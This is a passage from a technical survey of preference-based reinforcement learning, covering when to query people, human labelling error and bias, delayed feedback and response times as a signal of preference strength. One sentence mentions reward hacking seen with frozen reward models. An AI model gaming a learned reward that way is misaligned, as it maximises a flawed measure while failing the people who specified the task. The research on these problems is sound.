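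They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. An error-free program took the person's place and supplied corrective actions instead of comparisons. The agent also received a reward from the environment, so the experiment tests when to ask for help but not how to learn a reward from preferences.

| Rule | Success rate | Share of budget used | Queries per success | Return after query costs |
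|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ matched the success rate of constant feedback with about half as many queries, but asking at random did about as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is similarly useful at almost any moment. The query counts support this explanation. The agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 queries per success, so its episodes must have lasted little more than one step, which left almost no choice about when to ask.

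In the reported experiments, SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than asking at random, and it spread its questions more evenly, which could be easier on a human supervisor. But the experiments covered only one task, and the paper leaves a study across more random seeds for later. SPARQ also kept making some requests after the agent had learned the task, so the paper proposes stopping the requests once the success rate stays above a chosen level.

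This trigger would be harder to use with a learned reward, because the system would have no independent measure of progress. If it tracked the predicted reward, it could miss the moments when labels are most needed. For example, it would have measured only improvement during the reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen reward models. A stall can also come from a poorly tuned training algorithm, which more labels won't fix.

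## Human error and bias in the answers

A query is less useful if the person is likely to answer it wrongly. The calculations above used the same reliability for every answer, but people judge some pairs much more accurately than others, and the pairs they see change as the agent learns.

The rationality coefficient, beta, describes a person's reliability. With beta included, the Bradley-Terry formula for a reward gap of d is:

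P(better clip chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × d))

If beta is 0, the person chooses at random, however large the gap between the clips. As beta rises, the choices approach those of an oracle. At values in between, most errors happen when the clips are nearly equal. With a beta of 1, a person picks the better clip 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 99% of the time at a gap of 5.

### Six simulated teachers

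Lee and colleagues built all the simulated teachers in their benchmark from one program. For each pair of clips, the program follows four steps:

1. It skips the pair if both clips' total rewards are below a threshold.
2. It declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a second threshold.
3. Otherwise, it picks a clip with the probability in the formula above.
4. It reverses that choice with a fixed probability.

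The oracle has an infinite beta and never skips a query, declares a tie or reverses a choice. Each of the other teachers differs from the oracle in one setting. One has a beta of 1, and another reverses 10% of its choices. The short-sighted teacher multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

The thresholds for skips and ties both equal a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length, so they rise as the agent improves. If the policy averages 20 per clip, one teacher declares a tie when the rewards of two clips differ by less than 2, and another skips pairs in which both clips earn less than 2.

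Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method ten times with each teacher. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the oracle and from the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did poorly with the teachers that gave wrong labels, either because beta was 1 or because 10% of the labels were reversed. On the harder four-legged walking task, skips and ties led to better results than the oracle's labels.

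Ties may help because an ordinary label doesn't record how strong the preference is. If two clips have true total rewards of 20.0 and 20.1, the oracle still picks one, and fitting that label pushes the predicted totals apart. Fitting a tie pulls them together, which is closer to the truth.

One possible reason that reversing one label in ten does so much damage is how long the reward model trains. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) mention in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that PEBBLE's published code trains the reward model until it matches 97% of the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would match only 90%. To reach 97%, the network has to reproduce at least seven of every ten errors.

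Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by softening the labels, so that the preferred clip counted as 0.95 and the other as 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. This helped only marginally in five runs of two-legged walking with 500 labels. They describe the method as following Christiano and colleagues, but softening labels is different from assuming that 10% of answers are random. In the earlier example of an accidental answer, assuming random answers reduced the push to less than 0.001, while softening the label would leave it at 0.95. The weak result therefore isn't evidence against the original correction.

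### Which stage is hardest to judge

A teacher with a constant beta can be reliable at some stages of training and unreliable at others. In the walking tasks, a good walker earns a reward of almost 1 per step, or nearly 50 in a 50-step clip. The table shows an invented pair of clips from each of three stages, assuming that the policy earns the average of the two clips' rewards.

| Stage | Total rewards | Correct choices at beta 1 | Answer of the tie teacher |
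|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling on the floor | 1 and 1.5 | 62% | Picks the better clip |
| Learning to walk | 10 and 20 | Over 99.9% | Picks the better clip |
| Walking well | 44 and 45 | 73% | Tie |

Answers are most reliable in the middle of training, when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Early clips are all bad and late clips are all good, so the clips being compared differ little in quality at either stage. A decaying schedule therefore places many of its queries early, when answers are less reliable. Exploring before the first query should make the early answers more reliable. The teacher that reverses 10% of its choices is right 90% of the time at every stage, so it doesn't show this pattern.

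Selecting uncertain pairs can make answers even less reliable. Once a reward model is fairly accurate, its least certain predictions are often for pairs that really are close. If random pairs have a typical gap of 4 and the selected pairs a gap of 0.4, a person with a beta of 1 answers 98% of the random pairs correctly but only 60% of the selected ones. In Lee and colleagues' test with the tie teacher, uncertain pairs were still worth selecting, but that teacher recognised every tie. A person who guesses instead of declaring a tie adds a wrong label about half the time.

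The rising threshold for skips may also remove some stale queries. Suppose the agent in the table now walks well, and the system draws two old clips worth 1 and 1.5 from its store. The threshold has risen to about 4.5, so the teacher skips the pair. This could partly explain why skips helped on four-legged walking, where PEBBLE drew its clips from stored experience.

### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

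Hejna and Sadigh saw these problems when real people gave the answers. Their method first trains a reward model on ten earlier robot tasks, then adapts it to a new task with a few labels. In tests where a program gave the answers, it generally matched PEBBLE's usual results with a twentieth of the labels. Needing so few labels made it practical to train robot-arm policies from a person's answers.

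Hejna and Sadigh's system chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and people often saw two clips that looked identical. The clips might differ only by a slight change in the robot's joint positions, which a program can measure even when a viewer can't see it. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip difficult pairs and increased the share of random pairs. They also lengthened the training between labelling sessions, partly because people still made mistakes. Skipped pairs counted towards the label budget, which they didn't in Hu and colleagues' small human test, so the count reflects more of the person's effort.

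One expert gave all the labels for the main human experiments. On the two robot-arm tasks, the expert skipped fewer pairs of clips and answered more accurately with the pre-trained reward model than with PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh think the earlier tasks had taught the model to reward contact with objects, which made the clips easier to tell apart. A person's reliability can therefore depend on what the agent has learned to do.

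In a follow-up test, four people each gave 48 labels per policy on a simpler task, moving a two-jointed arm to a target. The method's performance declined only when fewer than 75% of the answers were correct. That threshold is a rough guide because there was only one policy per person for each method, and it may not apply to other tasks or larger label budgets.

### Labels on different scales

Errors also change the size of the rewards that the system infers. Suppose one clip's true reward is 1 higher than another's and the person's beta is 0.2. The person then picks the better clip only 55% of the time. A reward model that assumes a beta of 1 fits those answers with a reward gap of 0.2, a fifth of the true value.

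If every reward shrinks equally, the best policy stays the same, but the error matters when the person's reliability changes during training. Suppose a robot can walk upright but slowly, or stooped but fast. The person values an upright posture at 1 and speed at 0.6, so the slow, upright walk is better. The person labels posture early, while new to the task and with a beta of 0.2, and labels speed later, after practice has raised beta to 1.

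| | True value | Beta when labelled | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright posture | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Speed | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The fitted reward now favours the fast, stooped walk. More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct the reward, because the model already predicts how often the person chooses each clip. If beta had stayed at 0.2, the inferred values would have been 0.2 and 0.12, and the robot would have walked upright.

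The same distortion can arise if a careful contractor labels one stage and a careless contractor labels another. A system that knew each person's beta at each stage could correct the distortion by using that beta in the formula for each label, but it would still need more labels from the less reliable stage. Estimating a gap of 1 to the same precision takes about 20 times as many labels at a beta of 0.2 as at a beta of 1.

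### Estimating beta

Beta can be measured if the person answers questions about a reward function that the system already knows. In 2023, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proposed a calibration phase for this purpose. The researchers tell the person what reward to use, collect some answers, and choose the beta that makes those answers most probable. If every calibration pair has the same gap d and the person is right a fraction p of the time, the estimate is

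beta = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d

Someone who answers 15 of 20 questions correctly at a gap of 1 would have an estimated beta of 1.1. With so few answers, the estimate is imprecise. A person whose true beta is 1 could easily get 13 or 17 right, which would give estimates of 0.6 or 1.7.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on three kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, and stopping a robot partway through its route. They used small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells the agent crossed. The simulated person gave 20 calibration answers and then five answers about the unknown reward. When the person made many errors, the fitted beta led to much better policies than a default beta of 1 and did about as well as the true beta.

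Setting beta too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose two clips differ in true reward by 2 and the person picks the worse one. The true reward function gives that answer a probability of 40% if the system assumes a beta of 0.2, 12% at a beta of 1, and only 0.25% at a beta of 3. With a high beta, a single mistake can therefore almost rule out the true reward function. If the person never errs, the true function remains among the best explanations of their answers whatever beta the system assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low value when a good estimate isn't available.

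Beta mattered in these tests because the system chose among 1,000 fixed reward functions. A neural network free to rescale its rewards can compensate for a constant error in beta. Choosing a low beta doesn't correct for labels with different betas, since the system still treats them all as equally reliable.

Some human errors don't fit the formula. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave demonstrations while thinking only of the short term, paying too much attention to extreme moments, or expecting chance events to go too well or too badly. Fitting beta helped with the first two groups, but not with those who misjudged chance. A system that knew the exact bias often did far better than one that fitted beta.

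Beta also affects which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly reliable, because a demonstration is a choice among many possible behaviours. Comparisons gave more when people were unreliable, even if beta was the same for both kinds of feedback. An unreliable demonstrator often shows something uninformative, while a comparison can limit the choice to two options that matter. Ghosal and colleagues therefore question the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did.

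In a small study, seven people gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. The team fitted beta on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. The fitted value improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

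Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to adopt someone else's reward function, as the calibration requires. They also fitted one beta for each type of feedback and kept it constant over time, so the method doesn't yet address the walking robot's problem.

### Choosing whom to ask

If several people are available and their betas are known, the system can choose who answers each query. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the most reliable person is not always the best choice.

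One system keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each query, it calculates how close each teacher's answer would bring the distribution to the true function on average, then asks the teacher with the best expected result.

The table gives the information gained from one answer and shows why a less reliable teacher can be useful. In the first row, either of two clips is equally likely to be better, and the gap is 1 in both cases. In the second row, one clip is known to be better, but the gap could be 1 or 3.

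| What the system needs to learn | Teacher with beta 4 | Teacher with beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which clip is better | 0.87 bits | 0.16 bits |
| How much better it is | 0.01 bits | 0.07 bits |

The teacher with a beta of 4 picks the better clip at least 98% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 3, so its answers reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. The other teacher is right 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3, so its errors give information about the size of the gap, as the mistakes do in Knox and colleagues' gambling example.

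Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations. The system had to learn how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food contributed to the reward by querying 21 teachers with betas from 0 to 4. Over 100 queries, repeated with 100 different reward functions, choosing a teacher for each query worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher, always asking one with a beta of 1, or picking teachers at random. The system mostly asked reliable teachers at first, to find out which options were better, and moved to less reliable ones as it became more certain.

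A project with both experts and less careful labellers could use the experts early in training for the same reason. But the simulation assumed that every teacher wanted the same thing and had a known, constant beta, and it picked the restaurants at random. A system that could choose its queries might learn the size of the gap between two options by asking a reliable teacher to compare each with a third option of intermediate value. The advantage of less reliable teachers would then probably shrink.

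### Training people and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the formula instead of fitting the formula to people. They succeeded both by displaying each clip's reward total or regret and by training people to judge by one of the two. These tests used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' experiment.

In a proof of concept, 39 people saw reward totals, 43 saw regret and 42 saw neither. Displaying these values can't work in practice, because anyone who can calculate a clip's reward doesn't need the preference labels.

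Training people is more practical. Ten people in each group labelled the same 500 pairs between them. Those trained on reward totals learned to calculate them, then practised on 18 pairs and got feedback on 12. Training about doubled the time people took to finish the study.

Better agreement with the formula didn't always produce a better reward function. Labels from people trained on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than labels from untrained people, but labels from people trained on reward totals led to comparatively poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor policies to the hidden constant problem, which remains even when people answer consistently.

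The wording of a preference question is easy to change. The usual wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers towards reward totals by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" shifted them towards regret, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Only nine people answered each version, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

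In these experiments, the team also removed the least reliable labellers, who had failed a test of the rules or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This excluded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. A project that skips such checks may collect many labels from people who haven't understood the task, and no choice of beta would make those labels useful.

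### Judging before or after the consequences

People's answers also depend on how much they can see of an action's consequences. Suppose the van is 12 steps from its destination, beside a tunnel that is equally likely to take it to a place 3 or 15 steps from the destination. Entering is a good decision because the average remaining distance is 9 steps. If the van comes out 15 steps away, people will rate the clip badly if they judge the outcome but well if they judge the decision.

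If a clip stops as an agent reaches the entrance to a tunnel, people can judge only its decision to enter. If the clip continues, they also see the result, which helps when they can't foresee what an action will do but can mislead them when the result was mostly luck. Good and bad luck should average out over enough labels, but when there are few, some unlucky clips could teach the system to avoid the tunnel.

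Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels like this to the delivery game and tried to influence whether people judged outcomes or decisions. Ten people answered the usual question, ten chose the path with better decision-making, and ten chose the path they would "prefer to start with", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither new wording moved answers significantly towards its own target. The "start with" wording instead moved them significantly towards judging decisions. It also led to near-optimal policies more often when the system fitted a reward based on outcomes.

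It could be useful to collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery, comparing outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, while comparing decisions shows that buying a ticket is a bad idea. The two kinds of label would have to stay separate, because a system that fitted both with one formula would treat the disagreement between them as human error.

### Fatigue and drift

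A person's reliability can also change within a labelling session. If one person works through the whole label budget, they will be more tired when they judge the later clips, but also more practised.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that fatigue also explains why some people stopped following their training in a new task, a game about a spaceship. These people had learned to judge by regret, and their answers did not differ significantly from an untrained group's. They reported more difficulty staying focused and following the method than people trained on reward totals.

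Those reports don't show that the answers got worse during the session. The untrained group already judged largely by regret, which left little room for training to help. The regret-trained group's labels also led to near-optimal policies more often than the untrained group's did, which is hard to explain if the training only tired people out.

Hejna and Sadigh's expert did four tasks in a fixed order. The first took 22 minutes and the last about an hour. The expert trained the policies for both methods in parallel, so any fatigue should have affected both methods about equally. But because the order was fixed, the effects of practice and fatigue can't be separated from the difficulty of each task.

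Fatigue is hard to detect from ordinary labels because the clips change at the same time as the person. Suppose someone with a beta of 1 gets 88% of answers right on pairs with a gap of 2, and later gets only 73% right. The person's beta may have halved, or the gap may have halved because the agent now behaves more consistently. The formula gives the same probability in both cases.

Repeating calibration pairs with known rewards at the start and end of a session would keep the gap fixed. But reliably telling 88% from 73% takes about 100 answers each time, which would add 200 answers to a budget of 700. People might also remember some of the pairs. The time people take to answer may also indicate how hard a pair is, without any extra queries.

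People's preferences can drift over time, as can the reliability of their answers. Someone who has only seen a robot fall may be impressed when it stands, but later rate the same clip as poor. This shift in standards does little harm to comparisons, because the person judges both clips by the same standard. It is more serious if the person starts to care more about speed and less about posture, because early and late labels then reflect different reward functions. A system that keeps every label will fit a compromise between the two, while one that keeps only recent labels will follow the newer preference.

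## Answers that arrive late

If a person rates an agent by pressing a key while it acts, a delay makes it unclear which action they meant, so the agent can learn something false. Comparing recorded clips avoids this problem because the system knows exactly which behaviour each label describes. A late label on a clip is still accurate, but it may be too out of date to help.

### Which action the person meant

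*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The system learns to predict this feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered an action's long-term effects.

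In Tetris, the agent takes less than one action per second, so people can rate each action separately. Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, is much faster. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, but people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so the agent has always started another action before a person's rating key press arrives.

TAMER therefore spreads the credit from each key press over several recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the person's delay, and each action's credit is the probability, under that distribution, that the person was responding to a moment during that action. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The table shows the credit from one key press that arrives just as an action ends.

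| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2 to 0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before | None | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The system combines its predictions for these actions, weighted by credit, and compares the result with the feedback. It then corrects the predictions, making larger corrections for actions with more credit. A single key press can still reward the wrong action, but the neighbouring actions vary each time, so the action the person keeps praising should stand out after enough feedback.

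Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents this way. Over 20 episodes, their agents earned more total reward on average than two tuned agents that learned from the task's own reward.

The assumed delay can be badly wrong if people wait to see what happens before they respond. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had people train a neural network to play Atari bowling, which runs at about 20 steps per second. The researchers spread each rating evenly over the roughly 76 steps taken between about 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. People gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so each step received credit from about three ratings.

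Nine people trained agents with this wide window, and eight others used a distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, which puts most delays under a second. The wide window worked better. Warnell and colleagues think this was because people usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The wide window gives that period more than half the credit, while the other distribution gives it about 1%. This is a small test, with different people in each group and only one game, but the difference in credit makes the explanation plausible.

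### Feedback that is late, rare or stops

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used simulated observers to test what happens when the system ignores the delay. In a small maze, the observer gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 for any other move. The rating arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% and two steps late 10%.

The simplest way to use these ratings is to add each one to the task's reward when it arrives. An agent trained this way did better than one trained on the task's reward alone when the ratings came without delay, but about the same when they were delayed. In this test the agent only lost the benefit of the ratings, though Arakawa and colleagues warn that delayed feedback can have negative effects if the system ignores the delay.

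Their own method trains one network to predict the long-term reward from the task and another to predict the observer's rating. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions. The weight on the ratings falls by 0.01% per step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps, and the agent's choices gradually come to depend mostly on the predicted task reward.

The method wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, but it still learned faster than the alternatives. Together with the bowling result, this suggests that the assumed distribution needs to include the real delays but doesn't have to match their exact frequencies.

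Every method that used ratings did worse when they were less frequent, especially Deep TAMER, which has no other source of reward. When the observer stopped giving ratings after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while the combined method kept learning from the task's reward. An agent trained only on preferences has no task reward to learn from either, so once its labels run out, it depends on what the reward model has already learned.

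*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts each person's real-time ratings into local preference comparisons and fits a reward model to them, so that training can continue after the person has left. If a rating is matched to the wrong moment, the preference derived from it could also be wrong.

### Interventions that come too late

Delay also matters when a person supervises an agent and takes over the controls. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies systems that learn by imitating what an expert does after taking control. If the expert takes over just before a car hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on the road.

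One experiment measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid robot on three equally large sets of interventions from a program that acted as the expert. Delay here means how much error the expert let build up before taking over, not a number of seconds. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, which is 20% lower than with low delay.

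The remedy uses the same kind of comparison as preference-based learning. After an intervention, the expert rates how late it was on a scale from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that had already happened or that the expert could not prevent. The system then compares short segments of behaviour. Suppose an expert who tolerates errors up to level 3 intervenes in one segment, and an expert with a limit of 2 doesn't intervene in another. The total error must have exceeded level 3 in the first segment and stayed below level 2 in the second, so the first is worse.

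The system can't rank an intervention at level 1 against a segment without an intervention at level 3 this way, because the first error could be anything above 1 and the second anything below 3. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs it can rank, but the model predicts a cost instead of a reward. The policy learns to avoid actions with a high predicted cost as well as to imitate the expert.

Human experts supervised three simulated driving tasks. On the highway, the new method's cars travelled an average distance of 928, compared with 510 for imitation alone and 513 for imitation plus ordinary preference queries. They crashed or otherwise drove illegally in 34% of runs, compared with 85% and 83% for the other two methods. An earlier method treats the moments just before an intervention as bad and those well before it as good, and its cars travelled only 130. When an intervention came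 late, some of the moments it treated as good may already have contained the mistake.

The gain depended partly on knowing how late each intervention was. When the team replaced the experts' own ratings with the delay level it had asked them to aim for, the distance fell from 928 to 706. The new method also used extra unsupervised driving data, and the distance was 833 when those data were left out. The method's advantage was smaller at a roundabout, and at an intersection it completed the task about as often as imitation alone.

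Zhu and colleagues found that experts intervened late even without instructions to do so. Some reacted too slowly, and others waited to see whether the car would recover. People may also trust the agent more as it improves, so delays could grow during training.

### What the agent does while it waits

When people compare recorded clips, the main problem with delay is that the agent keeps training in the meantime. At 4 seconds per query, one person needs 200 seconds to answer 50 queries. At an assumed 1,000 steps per second, an agent takes 200,000 steps in that time. During a one-day wait, it would take 86 million steps, more than the 50 million in a full Atari run by Christiano and colleagues.

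Their Atari runs took about a day, at roughly 580 steps per second, so a label that took a day to arrive would come too late to affect training.

Whether a shorter delay matters depends on how quickly the policy changes. The table covers two invented policies, both at 1,000 steps per second. The behaviour of one changes noticeably every million steps, and that of the other every 20 million. The last two columns give the number of such changes during the wait.

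| Wait for the label | Steps taken meanwhile | Changes in a fast-learning policy | Changes in a settled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | 200,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 1 day | 86.4 million | 86 | 4.3 |

An hour's wait for an answer could make a clip out of date early in training, when a robot has just learned to stand up, but would matter little later, once its walk has settled. Asynchronous training of language models creates a similar lag.

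Slow answers also reduce the benefit of choosing recent clips. If the system keeps the latest ten episodes of 1,000 steps each, an agent running at 1,000 steps per second replaces all of them 20 times during a 200-second wait.

The delay continues after the person answers, because the reward model still has to train on the label. In the Atari system, the reward model cycled through its latest 3,000 labels and processed about one label for every ten steps the agent took. A full cycle lasted about 30,000 steps, or about 50 seconds at 580 steps per second, so a new label could take that long to have any effect.

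Using each answer immediately, instead of waiting for all 50, cuts the average delay from 200 seconds to about 100. If five people share the queries, the whole batch takes 40 seconds. Pausing the agent during labelling removes the problem, but 5,500 queries at 4 seconds each would add about six hours to a one-day run. Someone would also have to be available whenever the agent paused.

A stale label can still help the reward model stay accurate on old behaviour, but a team short of labels may not want to use many of them for this.

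### Contractors and uneven labelling

The behaviour contractors label also depends on when they work. Christiano and colleagues had contractors sign up for labelling slots in a spreadsheet. Contractors could start up to 30 minutes before or after the listed time on Atari, and up to 10 minutes before or after it on the robot tasks. The server sometimes ran out of clips, and contractors then had to wait a minute and refresh the page.

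The Atari schedule left little room for such delays. Under the published formula, a 50-million-step run that took one day needed roughly one label every four or five seconds when the agent began to learn, which is about as fast as one person could answer. A contractor who started half an hour late at that point would miss about a million training steps and 350 to 400 scheduled labels, and could hardly catch up alone.

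If someone catches up later using the agent's latest clips, they give the right number of labels but concentrate them in a short stretch of training. A person working continuously can give 200 labels in about 13 minutes, during which the agent takes less than half a million steps. The same 200 labels spread over six hours would sample behaviour from about 12.5 million steps. Clips from the short session might show many versions of one movement and miss the changes before and after it.

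Christiano and colleagues suspected that this kind of uneven labelling weakened the Atari results they got with human labels. They suggested that a better system for outsourcing the work could help.

The team blamed one contractor's timing for the irregular progress on Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot. The task had a budget of only 700 labels, so one person's timing could affect a large share of them. However, the team had no matching run with human labels on an even schedule to confirm the explanation.

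### Labels that are still missing

Delay can also distort the reward estimate if the system handles missing answers badly. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simpler setting called a dueling bandit. In each round, the agent picks two options from a set and later learns which one is preferred. Its choices don't affect which options it sees next, so old comparisons don't go stale through a shift in the state distribution.

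Each label arrives after a random number of rounds. The system waits up to M rounds and discards labels that arrive later. The method assumes that the probability ρ of a label arriving within M rounds is known.

The system records 1 if the first option wins and 0 if the second wins. If it also records 0 for a missing label, it introduces a bias by counting that label as a win for the second option. For example, if the first option wins 80% of comparisons but only half of the labels arrive in time, the system records a win for it just 40% of the time. The fitted reward would then rank the second option above the first.

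Inverse probability weighting corrects this by dividing each recorded win by ρ. With ρ at 0.5, each win that arrives counts twice, so the average rises from 40% back to 80%. If y is the label and P is the predicted chance that the first option wins, the loss becomes

L = −ωy ln P − (1 − ωy) ln(1 − P)

where ω is 1/ρ for a label that has arrived in time and 0 otherwise. This is the usual preference loss with ωy in place of y. The correction works on average but makes individual labels noisier. In the example, ωy is either 2 or 0, and its variance is 0.96, six times what it would be with complete labels.

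A simpler solution is to leave missing labels out of the fit. If the delay is unrelated to the answer, the first option still wins 80% of the labels that arrive, so leaving out the rest shouldn't cause bias. In this example, this method would also give a more precise estimate than weighting. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that weighting worked better in their tests, and suggest that the simpler method had too little data.

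Both methods can fail if the delay depends on the answer. If people respond faster when they prefer the first option, the labels that arrive in time will overrepresent that preference, and a single value of ρ can't correct for this.

For rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, Wang and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than

(√d + M) × d√T / (ρκ)

leaving out constants and logarithmic terms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps. M appears partly because the weighting doesn't fully correct the latest M rounds, whose labels have had less time to arrive. Because the bound grows with √T, average regret per round still shrinks towards zero as T increases. The delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

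A longer waiting window raises the bound by increasing M, but lowers it by increasing ρ, because fewer labels arrive too late. Suppose there are 20 features and each label has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so the average delay is ten rounds. The factor (√d + M)/ρ is 55 for a window of one round, 22 for eight rounds and 55 again for 50 rounds. The bound is lowest at about eight rounds, even though that window discards 43% of the labels. Since this is only an upper bound, a different window might work better in practice.

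The method also records each pair as soon as it chooses it, before the answer arrives. It can do this because its measure of uncertainty depends on the features of the options, not on which option won. This discourages it from repeatedly asking nearly the same question while it waits, which would also help a preference-based system with slow labellers.

Wang and colleagues tested the method without human labels, using artificial data and 29 tasks that involved finding the best of 500 candidate prompts for a language model. Weighting led to lower regret than leaving out missing labels or filling them in with the model's own predictions, which can reinforce its mistakes.

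They leave preference-based reinforcement learning with delayed feedback to future work. In that setting, the policy would keep changing while labels were missing, so both problems would occur together.

Researchers could test the effect of delay by holding back an oracle's labels from one group of agents for a fixed number of steps. A second group could receive the same number of labels at the same times, but on clips recorded just before each label arrived. Both groups would wait equally long for information, so a difference in their performance would show how much the age of the clips matters.

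## What response time reveals about a preference

A label records which clip a person chose but not how easily they chose it. People tend to answer quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close, so response time can help indicate how strong a preference is. Recording it requires no extra effort from the person. Psychologists explain the link between response time and preference strength with the drift-diffusion model, and since 2024 several groups have used this model to learn preferences from fewer answers.

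### Evidence that drifts towards a boundary

In the model, a person comparing clips A and B gathers evidence moment by moment. The evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting towards the better clip at a speed v, which equals the difference in value between the two. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary at a, and B if it reaches a lower boundary at −a. A more cautious person has a higher a, so they wait for more evidence and answer more slowly and more consistently.

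If the random part has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then for a positive v

P(better clip chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with 2a in place of beta, so the drift-diffusion model predicts choices in the usual way and also predicts how long they take.

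Now count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The mean choice is tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean time cancels the curve:

mean choice / mean decision time = v / a

The result is a linear measure of preference strength. The table gives values for a = 1.

| Drift v | Better clip chosen | Mean choice | Mean time | Choice / time | Labels without times worth one label with a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
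| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 | 34 |

A drift of 2 is hard to distinguish from a drift of 3 using choices alone. In 100 answers, a person would pick the worse clip about twice at a drift of 2 and probably never at a drift of 3. The mean response time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, almost a third, which is much easier to detect.

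The last column follows from variance formulas that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. Response time adds almost nothing for close pairs, but it provides most of the information for obvious pairs, where the choice is nearly certain in advance. Methods that select uncertain pairs avoid obvious ones because their labels reveal little, and using response times would weaken that reason for avoiding them.

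### Separating caution from strength

Choices alone reveal the product 2av, where v is the strength of the preference and a is the person's caution, while the ratio reveals v/a. For a given preference strength, more caution increases 2av and decreases v/a.

For the walking robot described earlier, choices alone undervalue posture because beta rose from 0.2 to 1 between the two sets of labels. If beta rose because the person grew more cautious, the ratio gives 10 for posture and 1.2 for speed, which overvalues posture instead. Multiplying the ratio by the estimate from choices alone cancels a. Half the product is v², whose square root gives the true values of 1 for posture and 0.6 for speed.

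Li and colleagues tested a combined estimator of this kind, taken from earlier work on mobile advertising, and found it less consistent than the plain ratio. But each simulated person had a fixed level of caution, so the test could not show this advantage.

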